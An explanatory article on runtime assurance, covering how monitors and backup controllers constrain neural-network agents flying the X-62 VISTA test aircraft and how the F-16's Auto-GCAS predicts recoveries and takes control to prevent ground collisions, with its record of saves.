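# Runtime assurance for AI pilots: the X-62 VISTA flights and the Auto-GCAS precedent

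## What did the Air Force put in control of the X-62, and what is runtime assurance?

The X-62A VISTA is a modified two-seat F-16 fighter that the US Air Force flies from Edwards Air Force Base in California to test flight-control software. Since December 2022, some of that software has consisted of neural networks that learned to fly by training in simulation, without a programmer writing out the maneuvers. While one of these networks is flying the aircraft, onboard equipment monitors quantities such as the load on the aircraft and disconnects the network when one of them reaches its limit. A safety pilot is aboard throughout and can take over at any time.

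Engineers call this kind of arrangement runtime assurance. A simpler, trusted system monitors a controller during operation and overrides or alters its commands when safety requires it. The usual precedent is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), in service on the F-16 since 2014, which takes control from a human pilot for a few seconds when the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

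### The aircraft and its operators

There is only one X-62. It started as an F-16D and first flew in April 1992 as the NF-16D VISTA, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *X-62 Variable-Stability In-Flight Test Aircraft*. VISTA stands for Variable In-flight Simulator Test Aircraft, and its purpose was to imitate other aircraft. A computer calculated how the imitated aircraft would respond to the pilot's stick and moved the F-16's control surfaces to produce that response. AINonline's *VISTA Testbed Becomes X-62A, Joins Skyborg Effort* (2021) describes a central control column connected to the simulated flight controls, separate from the F-16's own flight control system and sidestick.

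In 1993 engineers removed the VISTA equipment and fitted a nozzle that could redirect the engine's thrust, for research on air combat. They put the equipment back at the end of 1994, and the aircraft became a teaching tool at the Air Force Test Pilot School. Almost a thousand students and staff had used it by 2021, many to practice on simulated aircraft with dangerously poor handling, the school's chief test pilot told Casem (2021) in *NF-16D VISTA becomes X-62A, paves way for Skyborg autonomous flight tests*. That history helps explain why the aircraft suited learned agents, since it was already designed to switch to unfamiliar control laws and back to its own.

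The Air Force renamed the aircraft X-62A on June 14, 2021, during an upgrade that replaced the VISTA simulation system (VSS), the equipment that lets experimental control software fly the aircraft. According to Hatch's *Outgoing director of research at TPS shapes legacy via X-62A VISTA*, the upgrade began as a simple update and grew under Malcolm Cotting, then the school's director of research. The aircraft gained a computer that could run learned agents and a System for Autonomous Control of the Simulation (SACS), which connects outside software to the flight controls. By December 2022, learned agents were flying the aircraft.

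The Test Pilot School operates the aircraft. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), the agents in those first flights came from two programs. Air Combat Evolution (ACE) belongs to DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and uses dogfighting within visual range as its test problem. AFRL's own program, Autonomous Air Combat Operations (AACO), worked on engagements beyond visual range. Engineers could swap one program's software for the other's in minutes. Calspan, a flight-research company, supplied the original simulation system and supports the aircraft along with Lockheed Martin. Lockheed Martin's *X-62A-VISTA* lists the company's contributions as SACS and the Model Following Algorithm, the software that now makes the X-62 imitate other aircraft.

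The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) reports that in April 2026 agents aboard the X-62 intercepted airborne targets using data from an infrared sensor, part of an upgrade that the Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center is funding. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent was flying a converted F-16 from the ordinary fleet, again with a pilot aboard who can use a switch to change between human and AI control.

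### What a learned agent sends to the aircraft

The F-16 is a fly-by-wire aircraft, which means the stick has no mechanical link to the control surfaces. Instead, it sends a computer an electrical command, for instance to roll at a certain rate, and the computer works out how far to move the elevators, ailerons and rudder. Software can therefore take the pilot's place by sending the same sort of command. For a simulated X-62, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) used a neural network that output a throttle setting, a roll rate and a load factor. On the real aircraft, SACS turns a load-factor command into a pitch-rate command, and lower layers of software turn that into movements of the control surfaces (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, 2026).

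Load factor is lift divided by weight, given in g. In straight and level flight it is 1 g. In a level turn, part of the lift pulls the aircraft sideways, so total lift has to increase to keep supporting the weight. The load factor is then 1 divided by the cosine of the bank angle, or 2 g at 60 degrees of bank and 5 g at about 78 degrees. High load factors strain the airframe and can make a pilot pass out, so a safety system has to limit the load factor an agent commands.

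Most learned agents of this type are trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error toward a reward. At each time step the agent receives an observation, outputs an action, and receives a number that scores the result. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes how the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights over thousands to millions of simulated interactions so that its actions earn more reward. The result is a policy, a mapping from observations to actions. A control engineer would call it a control law, although no engineer wrote it. Hobbs and Li (2023) note in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* that even when engineers know every weight in such a network, it is effectively a black box, because the weights interact in ways too complex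 for a person to follow.

### How runtime assurance works

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a standard introductory tutorial whose lead author works at AFRL, splits control into two parts. A primary controller, human or software, flies the mission. A separate mechanism between the primary controller and the aircraft handles all safety enforcement. In the most common design, that mechanism has a monitor, which tracks the aircraft's state; a backup controller, which is a simple, predetermined control law; and decision logic, which determines which controller's command reaches the aircraft.

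The monitor must check whether the aircraft can stay within its limits, as well as whether it is within them now. The tutorial gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car still satisfies the rule "do not hit the wall", but the driver can no longer avoid hitting it. Hobbs and colleagues call the states that satisfy the rules now the constraint set. The safe set is a smaller region inside it, containing the states from which a given control law can keep satisfying the rules indefinitely.

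The car is in the safe set as long as its speed v satisfies v² ≤ 2ad, where a is its maximum braking deceleration and d is its distance to the wall. A car that can brake at 1 g needs about 330 feet to stop from 100 miles per hour, and two feet from the wall it has to be going slower than 8 miles per hour. The monitor therefore has to act at a distance that depends on the car's speed and brakes. A fixed warning line two feet from the wall would be too late for a faster car.

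A fighter has many more variables than a car and no formula this tidy, and it cannot stop in midair. One solution is to have the monitor rehearse the escape in a fast simulation. In each control cycle:

1. The primary controller issues a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state the aircraft would reach if it carried out that command.
3. From that predicted state it simulates the backup controller taking over, and checks that the aircraft stays within its limits all the way and ends in a condition already known to be safe, such as circling at a fixed height.
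4. If the check succeeds, the decision logic lets the command through. If it fails, the backup controller flies.

The backup is then always available, because the system rejects any command that would make it unavailable. The weakness is in step 3, because the prediction is only as accurate as the model of the aircraft used to make it, and errors tend to grow the further ahead the monitor predicts.

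The alternative is to work out a safe region in advance and have the monitor check only whether the aircraft is approaching its edge. This takes far less computing in flight, but for a complicated vehicle the advance calculation may be intractable or may produce a region much smaller than necessary. Designers also have to leave a buffer inside the true limit so that the recovery has room to finish. The X-62's safety trips, the automatic disconnections described at the start, resemble this approach because they act when a monitored quantity reaches a preset limit.

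### Switching, latching and filtering

Designs also differ in what happens after the monitor detects danger. In a switching design, the backup controller completely replaces the primary controller. If it returns control as soon as the danger condition clears, the two can alternate rapidly, which is rough on passengers and wears out actuators. Latched switching avoids this by keeping the backup in control until a separate release condition is met, such as a fixed time passing, the aircraft reaching a particular attitude, or a person deciding it is safe to resume.

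Filtering leaves the primary controller connected and changes its command, ideally by as little as possible. If an agent commands 6 g when the limit is 4 g, a filter could pass on 4 g and let the agent continue its turn, whereas a switching system would give control to a backup controller. In the version Hobbs and colleagues describe in their tutorial, the filter solves a small optimization problem every cycle to find the permitted command closest to the agent's. Filtering intervenes more smoothly than switching, but it requires more computation and its mechanism is more complicated to verify.

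An aircraft can carry more than one runtime assurance system. Hobbs and colleagues analyze the hazards of a hypothetical flight test in which a filter corrects a neural network's commands and the test aircraft's safety trips monitor both. They class the trips as a second, switching form of runtime assurance. When a trip fires on the X-62, it turns off the experimental software, and the jet goes back to handling like an ordinary F-16. Because the flight envelope is restricted, the safety pilot then has room to recover the jet. This is looser than the textbook arrangement because the safety pilot is part of the backup controller.

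### Why engineers want it

The usual ways of showing that flight software is safe are hard to apply to a learned agent. It has no written rules for an inspector to check, and flying it long enough to gain confidence from experience alone would take an impractical number of hours. Retraining produces a new controller, so the old evidence may no longer hold. With runtime assurance, engineers focus on verifying the monitor, the decision logic and the backup controller. According to the tutorial, this work does not grow as the primary controller becomes more complex, and engineers need not repeat it whenever the primary controller changes.

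The X-62 teams have relied on this. An AACO official quoted by AFRL said the design of the safety trips let the team fly an agent, update it from the flight data and fly it again within hours, without airworthiness problems. Hatch gives 14 hours as the fastest turnaround for an updated agent. These are the programs' own accounts, but the logic is sound, because a safety case that never depended on the agent still holds when the agent changes.

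The runtime assurance system must itself be verified. Many engineers keep the switching logic simple and the backup maneuver fixed so that they can analyze both thoroughly. Others don't assume that the backup controller will always find an escape path. Their system stores the last path that passed its checks and flies it if the backup controller fails to produce a new one.

The strongest claim in the tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues is that a properly assured mechanism keeps the system safe for all time, whatever the primary controller does. This is a theorem about a mathematical model, and they say it no longer holds when the real vehicle departs significantly from that model. It also covers only the limits that engineers thought to specify, so the monitor would not intervene if an agent flew a hopeless dogfight within them. Because runtime assurance adds parts that can fail and openings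 for a cyberattack, Hobbs and colleagues advise against it where a simple controller would do the job or where engineers can exhaustively verify the primary one. They don't regard it as a replacement for having some confidence in the primary controller.

### Why Auto-GCAS counts

The primary controller in this scheme can be a person. In an F-16 with Auto-GCAS, it is the pilot. The monitor compares a predicted recovery path with the terrain, the backup controller rolls the wings level and then pulls 5 g, and the switch leaves the backup in control until the aircraft is clear of the ground. Hobbs and Li put a human pilot and a trained neural network in the same place in their diagram, as a black box whose output the safety system monitors regardless of how that output is produced. They also point out that Auto-GCAS contains no machine learning. It qualifies as runtime assurance because it sits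 between the pilot and the flight controls and can override the pilot, which would be equally true if the pilot were software. With a human pilot, but not a learned agent, the system must also wait until an alert pilot would already have pulled up, or pilots will come to see it as a nuisance and switch it off.

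## How does Auto-GCAS decide when to take control from the pilot?

Auto-GCAS takes control when waiting any longer would make it too late to avoid the ground. Throughout a flight, software on the F-16 predicts the path the aircraft would follow if an automatic recovery began immediately. The pilot keeps control as long as that path clears the ground by a set margin.

Auto-GCAS exists because pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground, typically when they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. Earlier safety systems on the F-16 only warned them. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) explains why that wasn't enough. A warning has to come early enough for the pilot to react, so it also sounds in dives the pilot has under control, and pilots learn to ignore it. An automatic recovery doesn't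 have to allow for human reaction time, so it can start later than any useful warning.

### One cycle of the calculation

Each cycle starts with the aircraft's position and motion, which come mostly from GPS and inertial navigation. The software also uses bank angle, speed and weight. The first version, in the mid-1980s, used a radar altimeter, which measured the distance to the ground directly below and could not detect a mountain ahead. In 1992 engineers switched to a digital elevation map, which lets the software look up the height of the ground several miles away in any direction.

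The software then predicts a recovery. In *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, Skoog (2009), who managed the project at NASA, divides the prediction into three phases. In the delay phase, the aircraft continues its current motion, because the recovery takes a moment to begin. In the maneuver phase, a model of the autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls 5 g. In the last phase, the aircraft climbs, at first losing speed as it gains height. The calculation includes the aircraft's weight, available thrust and load, because a heavily loaded F-16 responds differently from an empty one.

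Next, the software extracts the relevant terrain from the map. Griffin and colleagues describe a fan-shaped scan area whose narrow end is just in front of the aircraft. In a turn, the fan leans into the turn. In a steep dive, it becomes an octagon because the aircraft could come out of the dive in any direction. The software divides the area into strips across the direction of flight and keeps only the highest point in each, which produces a two-dimensional side view of the terrain. This method errs toward caution because it treats a peak at the edge of the scan as if it were straight ahead.

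Finally, the software lays the predicted path over the terrain profile. At each point along the path, the spare clearance is

c = h − T − B

where h is the aircraft's predicted height, T is the height of the terrain and B is a safety buffer. If c reaches zero at any point, the software requests a recovery.

The buffer allows for small errors in every other number in the calculation. The FAA VAIL project's *GCAS details*, a guide to an open-source system related to the F-16's, lists four sources of error: the aircraft's measured position, the predicted path, the terrain map, and the height lost while the computers process and pass on the command. In the open-source system, these add up to a couple of hundred feet. F-16 pilots can choose between a normal buffer and a smaller one for low flying, which gives less protection.

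Engineers measure how late a recovery starts by its available reaction time, the number of seconds it could still be delayed before the aircraft would hit the ground. At zero, the aircraft would just scrape the surface. Amy Burns, who managed the program at AFRL, said pilots diving at the ground in flight tests did not want this figure to fall below about 1.5 seconds. She told Air Force Magazine that her team therefore designed Auto-GCAS to act when between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds remained.

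### Why it predicts the recovery path

The height an aircraft loses during a recovery depends heavily on its speed and dive angle. Extending the aircraft's current path and intervening a fixed number of seconds before impact would be simpler, but no single number suits every dive.

Suppose an aircraft is diving at speed V, with its path at an angle γ below the horizon. It takes t seconds to roll upright and then pulls n g. During the roll it keeps descending at V·sin γ. During the pull, its path rotates upward at a rate of g(n − cos γ)/V. Adding up the descent until the path is level gives

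height lost = (V²/g)·ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)] + V·sin γ·t

In a 50-degree dive at 230 meters per second (about 450 knots), an aircraft that takes two seconds to roll and then pulls 5 g loses about 350 meters during the roll and 460 during the pull, for a total of about 810 meters (2,700 feet). Each second of delay adds another 580 feet, so the design window of 0.25 to 0.8 seconds corresponds to about 145 to 460 feet of spare height.

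In a shallower dive of 10 degrees, with everything else the same, the recovery needs only about 330 feet. It can start as late as 2.5 seconds or so before the aircraft would hit the ground on its current path, compared with about 4.6 seconds in the steep dive. An alarm set at 2.5 seconds would therefore come about two seconds too late in the steep dive, and one set at 4.6 seconds would interrupt the shallow dive about two seconds early. Predicting the recovery for each dive avoids both errors.

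The formula assumes that speed stays constant, that the dive angle doesn't change during the roll, and that the aircraft reaches 5 g the instant the roll ends. Auto-GCAS uses a detailed simulation because a real aircraft gains or loses speed and takes time to build up g. The formula still gives a reasonable estimate. *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a journalist's report of a flight in the 1998 test aircraft, describes a simulated blackout in which the jet reached 530 knots and 55 degrees nose-down. The system took control at about 12,200 feet, and the jet leveled out 280 feet above a 6,000-foot artificial floor. If engineers measured that floor from the desert surface, which had an elevation of about 2,300 feet earlier in the flight, the jet lost about 3,600 feet. The formula gives the same figure if the roll takes 1.5 seconds.

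The strength of the pull matters just as much. At 2 g, the pull in the 50-degree example would use about 5,400 feet, compared with 1,500 feet at 5 g. A weaker recovery has to start much earlier, when a competent pilot might still be planning to pull up. *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)* (Suplisson, 2015) therefore requires a recovery to be both "aggressive" and "timely". A single preplanned roll and 5 g pull meets both requirements in a fighter, which climbs well, but Suplisson finds it unsuitable for transports, tankers and bombers. The open-source system, written for aircraft with less climbing power, predicts the paths of a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn. It takes control only when the last path still available is about to become impossible, and then flies that path.

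### Fitting the prediction to the aircraft

Auto-GCAS will act too late if the model predicts a tighter recovery than the aircraft can fly, and it will interrupt pilots who are in no danger if the predicted recovery is too wide. The open-source system's developers recommend recording many recoveries, in simulation or in flight, with the same autopilot that will fly the real ones. Engineers fit the model to part of the data and test it on the rest. If the model has only captured details peculiar to the first part, its errors will be larger on the second.

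For the F-16, Skoog's test plan measured the errors from navigation, the terrain map and the autopilot separately. Engineers used flights to validate the simulation and to collect data where they knew the simulation was poor. The tests covered speeds from 200 knots to the maximum, dives of up to 90 degrees, upright and inverted flight, and different loads under the wings. Edwards AFB's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports that engineers later adjusted the predictions, recoveries and altitude buffers to widen protection and reduce unneeded activations.

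Crews could not safely dive at a mountain and wait for the system to act, so engineers simulated every run beforehand, and the first flights left at least four seconds of available reaction time. When crews re-created particular accidents, they worked down through three and two seconds to 1.5, and stopped sooner if they became uncomfortable. Even 1.5 seconds is earlier than the fielded system normally acts. In 1998, test teams set an artificial floor high above the real ground, which let the system act at its normal time with air still below. In one test, a 30-degree dive at a mountainside, no pilot in the program would accept a floor lower than 100 feet. Flight tests could therefore check the timing and shape of the recovery, but engineers relied more on the terrain map and the model for the last few hundred feet.

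### The recovery and the return of control

In the 1998 aircraft, two arrowheads appeared on the pilot's head-up display five seconds before a recovery and moved toward each other. When their points met, a voice called "Fly-up!" and the autopilot took over. If the aircraft was upside down with its nose low, the autopilot first pushed to minus 1 g, which moved the nose toward the sky. It then rolled at 180 degrees per second. Once the bank angle was below 90 degrees, it began to pull, increasing by about 4 g per second up to 5 g. At speeds too low for 5 g, it pulled as hard as the wings allowed.

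Once the aircraft was clear of the terrain, a voice told the pilot, "You got it!" Some recoveries are very short. When the test pilot flew level over a peak and barely touched the buffer, the journalist felt only a slight bump.

Pilots wanted to be able to overrule the autopilot at any time, and at first the test team let them. The team found that even a slight stick movement in the wrong direction could push the aircraft below the altitude floor. In hard pull-ups, an override lasting 0.3 seconds caused the aircraft to lose hundreds of feet. The team then blocked the pilot's roll and yaw commands during a recovery but allowed the pilot to pull harder. The pilot could still stop the recovery altogether by pressing a paddle switch on the stick or pushing forward with 19 pounds of force. These changes made a disoriented pilot less likely to spoil a recovery by accident.

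The fielded system also lets pilots stop a recovery or add to its pull. In an early save reported by Air Force Magazine, the pilot pulled 7 g and bottomed out 1,680 feet above the ground, about 1,300 feet higher than the system would have alone. Pilots can also start a recovery themselves, for instance if they are disoriented.

### Three requirements in order of priority

Preventing a collision is the lowest of the system's three main requirements. Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, gives the Air Force's definitions, which amount to the following:

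1. **Do no harm.** The system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or the pilot, or put either in danger.
2. **Do not interfere.** Pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets, dogfight and fly in close formation without interruption.
3. **Prevent collisions.** The system must maneuver the aircraft away from the ground.

When two of these conflict, the higher one takes priority. Griffin and colleagues explain that if a recovery might cause harm or prevent the pilot from carrying out the mission, the system has to stay inactive even though the aircraft may be about to crash. Hobbs and colleagues list some of the resulting rules. Auto-GCAS doesn't start a recovery during landing or aerial refueling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, when its wings are close to stalling, or when equipment that the system depends on has failed.

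The rule about failed equipment shows the ranking most clearly. Suppose a faulty navigation unit indicates that an upright F-16 is upside down. An autopilot acting on this data would roll the aircraft onto its back and pull it toward the ground. To prevent this, separate integrity monitors check the data and the components before they allow a recovery. Some checks simply confirm that a component is still sending its regular signal, or that a reading is within a believable range. If a check fails, the pilot keeps control but no longer has Auto-GCAS protection.

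The monitors also affect where the software can run. The part of Auto-GCAS that commands the recovery must run in the flight control computer, which has several redundant channels and meets the strictest certification standards. The terrain scan and path prediction can run on ordinary avionics without backup, because the monitors in the flight control computer can block requests from faulty equipment. Burns calls the system "purely a software update" for later F-16s, which already had digital flight controls.

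When some of its data are doubtful, Auto-GCAS needs to be inactive only if the remaining information isn't good enough for a safe recovery. In the 1998 aircraft, for example, software used the radar altimeter to check the aircraft's position against the terrain map. The altimeter couldn't detect the ground whenever the aircraft was inverted, so the software then relied on height from the inertial system.

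The argument for this ranking is that there are far more opportunities for false alarms than for real collisions. Nearly every minute of flying involves no imminent crash, so even rare false recoveries could cause more accidents than the system prevents, particularly when the aircraft is in close formation or near the ground. An inactive system leaves the pilot in the same position as before Auto-GCAS existed. But some pilots will crash when a recovery based on imperfect data would have saved them.

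Avoiding interference ranks second, ahead of preventing crashes, even though an unneeded pull-up usually does less damage than a crash. This is because pilots switch off a system that interrupts them too often, as the next section describes. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) tested a NASA system tuned for a light aircraft. It protected the aircraft in 98.5 percent of more than 60,000 simulated conditions, but it would have intervened without need on more than 30 percent of the recorded flights they ran it on. By the F-16's ranking, that system still needs work despite its excellent protection.

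People who accept the ranking can also disagree about particular rules. In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap*, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) adopt the same three requirements for light civil aircraft. But they argue that an unusual speed, bank or pitch angle should not block a recovery, even if the recovery is then less likely to work. A pilot who is about to hit the ground may well have let the aircraft get into such a state.

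### The Arizona save of May 2016

On May 5, 2016, a foreign student pilot was practicing air combat with the Arizona Air National Guard. He rolled into a hard turn and lost consciousness at about 8.3 g. The nose of his F-16 began to drop with the afterburner at full power. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the jet then fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds.

Aviation Week published the declassified cockpit video with readings from the last seconds of the dive. The War Zone's *Watch a Computer Save this G-Stricken F-16 Pilot from Certain Death* and Jalopnik's *Watch An F-16 Save The Life Of Its Unconscious Pilot* reproduce those readings. Altitudes are above sea level.

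| Time | Altitude | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 4 seconds before recovery | 12,320 ft | 587 knots | The nose was almost 50 degrees down. The instructor radioed "two recover," using the student's position in the formation. |
| About 2 seconds before recovery | 10,800 ft | 613 knots | The dive had steepened to 55 degrees. The instructor called again. |
| Recovery began | 8,760 ft | 652 knots | Auto-GCAS took control as the instructor made a third call. |
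| Lowest point | About 4,370 ft | Not given | The radar altimeter showed as little as 2,940 ft. |

At 12,320 feet, the instructor was already shouting, but Auto-GCAS did not intervene because the predicted recovery still cleared the ground. The two altitude readings at the lowest point imply that the ground was roughly 1,400 feet above sea level, so the recovery began about 7,300 feet above the ground. Shapiro writes that the student was less than four seconds from death, but at the aircraft's rate of descent, a straight path to the ground would have taken seven or eight seconds.

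Most of that height was needed for the recovery. With a 55-degree dive, 652 knots, a 5 g pull and two seconds for the roll, the formula gives about 5,600 feet. The true figure was probably higher, because cockpit displays normally show calibrated airspeed, which is lower than true speed at altitude. The jet was reportedly already supersonic at 587 knots, which suggests that these were calibrated readings. If so, its true speed when the recovery began was about 720 knots, and the formula gives about 6,600 feet. That would leave about 700 feet, or less than a second of further delay, which is consistent with the timing Burns describes. This estimate is rough because it assumes flat ground and constant speed.

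The jet actually lost about 4,400 feet, partly because the student woke up during the recovery and also pulled up. *Auto-GCAS at work*, a forum post that reproduces the Aviation Week account, says the extra pull briefly raised the load factor to 9.1 g. The roll may also have taken less than two seconds.

The instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, couldn't tell at first whether the student or the computer had recovered the jet, but the cockpit video showed it was the computer. In Thuloweit's *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, the student recalls waking to the word "recover," being confused for about a second, and then seeing the ground and pulling. Auto-GCAS had already started the recovery by then. AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot* describes the dive as inverted, so if the student had woken without Auto-GCAS and pulled back on the stick, he would have steepened it. He would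 have had to work out which way was up and roll the aircraft first, while losing about 1,000 feet every second. The F-16's older warning system called "pull up" only at around 8,000 feet, after the automatic recovery had begun.

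## How well has Auto-GCAS worked, and why do pilots accept it?

The Air Force counts the Arizona student as the fourth pilot saved by Auto-GCAS. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the total has since reached 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. None of the earlier warning systems had lowered the F-16's accident rate. But these saves are too few to establish how reliable Auto-GCAS is, and some of the figures its developers quote are design goals.

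### From experiment to fleet

Engineers had a working version of Auto-GCAS on an experimental F-16 in the mid-1980s. According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research center, data storage was not yet good enough to put it on operational aircraft. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides for air safety investigators, treats the long delay as a case of distrust in automation. Storage can't be the whole explanation, because the test aircraft already used a digital terrain map in 1992.

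The F-16 received six different warning systems, but Burns, the AFRL program manager, told Air Force Magazine that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. Serious work on an automatic system for the fleet began in early 2007, after the Pentagon ordered the services to address the leading causes of accidents. AFRL and NASA flew 103 test flights, finishing in the fall of 2010. Air Combat Command, which oversees the Air Force's fighters, reports that the aircraft made 1,670 automatic recoveries in those tests without a failure. The analysis that persuaded the Air Force estimated that each dollar spent on Auto-GCAS would save $65 worth of aircraft.

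The Air Force began installing the system in September 2014 on its Block 40 and 50 F-16s, later production models with digital flight control computers. By 2016 more than 600 aircraft had it. Older F-16s, which mostly belong to the Air National Guard and Reserve, had analog computers with no software to modify, so engineers first had to add digital processor cards and a new motherboard. Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology* gives 2020 as the expected date for the Guard's Block 30 aircraft.

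The F-35 received Auto-GCAS in 2019, about five years earlier than the Air Force had once planned. The F-22 version also recovers the aircraft automatically, but it acts at a preset altitude instead of scanning the terrain. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026), work to expand and upgrade the F-16 system was continuing in May 2026. Israel has since signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars for a system that would take control of its F-16s in the same way, according to Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים*.

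### Counting the saves

Auto-GCAS made its first save in November 2014, when a pilot dived too steeply or too long while strafing a ground target. The second came less than two months later, on a training flight over the Mediterranean. That pilot wrote to thank the AFRL team and said he had known both F-16 pilots who had recently died in crashes without the system.

Auto-GCAS saved two more pilots over Nevada, on January 23 and July 16, 2020. Both had passed out, according to Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year*. A warning would not have helped them or the Arizona student while they were unconscious.

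An automatic recovery counts as a save only after the Air Force Safety Center has reviewed it. A spokesman quoted by Asia Times said the review could take up to three months while investigators gathered data. The investigators have to judge what the pilot would have done in the next second or so if the system hadn't intervened. The late trigger makes this easier to judge, because a pilot who hasn't reacted by then probably wasn't going to.

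| Date of count | Aircraft | Pilots | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2020 | 9 | 10 | Asia Times |
| After the July 2020 save | 10 | 11 | AFRL |
| Undated | 11 | 12 | AFRL |
| Undated | 12 | 13 | Lockheed Martin |

Each count has one more pilot than aircraft because one of the jets was a two-seater. The highest official count is 11 aircraft, while Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-16, counts 12. Lockheed Martin must have updated the total on its page separately from the rest of the text, which still describes the 2019 fielding on the F-35 as a future event.

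These totals are probably out of date. The Air Force confirmed ten saves in the first six years, or about 1.7 a year. At that rate there would be about 20 by now, but the published counts have grown by only one or two since July 2020. Saves may have become rarer, but it seems more likely that nobody has updated the public figures. The Air Force's May 2026 account gives no total.

### Does it prevent 98 percent of these crashes?

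AFRL attributes 75 percent of F-16 deaths to pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground, and says Auto-GCAS can prevent 98 percent of those crashes. If both figures are right, the system could prevent almost three-quarters of all F-16 deaths.

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) says that engineers designed Auto-GCAS to prevent up to 98 percent of historical incidents. The 98 percent figure is therefore an estimate of how many past crashes the system would have stopped, not a measurement of its performance in service.

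The record in service is too short to confirm the 98 percent figure. Even 12 saves with no failures would be compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78 percent, because a system that works in 78 percent of real emergencies still has a 5 percent chance of succeeding 12 times in a row (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). Supporting 98 percent with the same confidence would take about 150 saves without a failure.

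The 1,670 test recoveries are a much larger sample, but crews planned them in advance and flew them with equipment they had checked. They are good evidence that the recovery works once it starts. They are weaker evidence of what happens when a pilot gets into trouble with a faulty sensor, or in one of the conditions in which Auto-GCAS is designed to stay inactive.

### Crashes since 2014

The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* makes the stronger claim that F-16s with Auto-GCAS had no such accidents in more than eight years. Kevin Price, a fighter specialist at AFRL and a retired F-16 pilot, is a little more careful, saying the system has "essentially solved" ground collisions. AFRL limits his remark to the Air Force's Block 40 and 50 jets.

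If the number of ground collisions really is zero, luck is unlikely to explain it. Price says the Air Force lost an average of one F-16 a year to midair collisions, which account for about 24 percent of losses. Lockheed Martin attributes 26 percent of losses to ground collisions, while AFRL attributes roughly half. These figures imply that one to two F-16s a year hit the ground, or at least eight in eight years across the whole fleet. Some of those jets didn't have Auto-GCAS, but even if we expected only four crashes among equipped aircraft, the chance of seeing none would be about 2 percent. The saves are further evidence, since investigators think each one would otherwise have been a crash.

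It is less clear what the zero covers. Pilots can switch Auto-GCAS off, and it deactivates itself when it detects certain faults. The FAA VAIL Project doesn't explain how it would classify a crash in either case, and it lists no accident investigations. A crash with the system switched off wouldn't be a failure of the software, but it would show that installing the software isn't enough to protect a pilot.

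The best-documented crashes involved aircraft without the system. In 2001 Major Aaron George, a test pilot at Edwards, flew into the ground with a photographer, Judson Brohmer, aboard. The commander of George's old squadron said an automatic recovery could have saved both men (Thuloweit, *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*). Matthew LaCourse, a contract pilot and retired officer, became disoriented during an intercept and crashed into the Gulf of Mexico on November 6, 2014, the same month as the system's first save. On December 1, Captain William Dubois lost his bearings while approaching to land at a base in the Middle East and hit the ground.

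The pilot saved over the Mediterranean thought that Auto-GCAS might have prevented both of the 2014 crashes. That is less certain for Dubois's crash, because the system doesn't start a recovery during landing, to avoid interrupting normal landings. If he had already configured the jet to land, Auto-GCAS would probably have stayed inactive.

The fielded system has also had faults. Thuloweit mentions that the Edwards testers try out fixes for problems found in service, although he doesn't describe any of them.

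### Why pilots leave it on

From 2012 to 2014, Nhut Ho, an engineering professor at California State University, Northridge, led an Air Force-funded study of what makes people trust or distrust Auto-GCAS. The researchers then studied pilots in the field, according to Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*.

Lyons and colleagues report the part of the study about test pilots. The researchers interviewed fifteen test pilots at Edwards for 20 minutes to an hour each, using an online survey beforehand to help them choose questions. They then looked for common themes in the interviews.

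The pilots cared most about false alarms. Engineers had dealt with these by asking pilots to fly toward terrain and pull up at the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, to catch runs where they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. This gave the engineers what they call a nuisance budget, the time between when a pilot would no longer object to an automatic recovery and the last moment when a recovery would still clear the ground. It is about 1.5 seconds by Burns's figures.

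Earlier designers had measured nuisance by height above the ground, but the Auto-GCAS team used time. Lyons and colleagues report that a single equation can approximate the time criterion, and that the criterion is the same for all aircraft because the separate requirement for an aggressive recovery already accounts for how each one handles.

The maneuver also helped pilots accept Auto-GCAS. They learn to roll level and pull when they are too close to the ground, so the system does what they would have wanted to do. The converging arrowheads on the head-up display let them see an activation coming. They had also watched the system work many times in tests.

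These interviews help explain why some pilots trust the system, but they can't show how widespread that trust is. The sample was small, and the pilots had far more experience with Auto-GCAS than an ordinary squadron pilot would. One of the researchers, Mark Skoog, had managed the development project at NASA. Lyons and colleagues also don't give a rate of nuisance activations in service, which would be the most direct check on the pilots' main reason for trusting the system.

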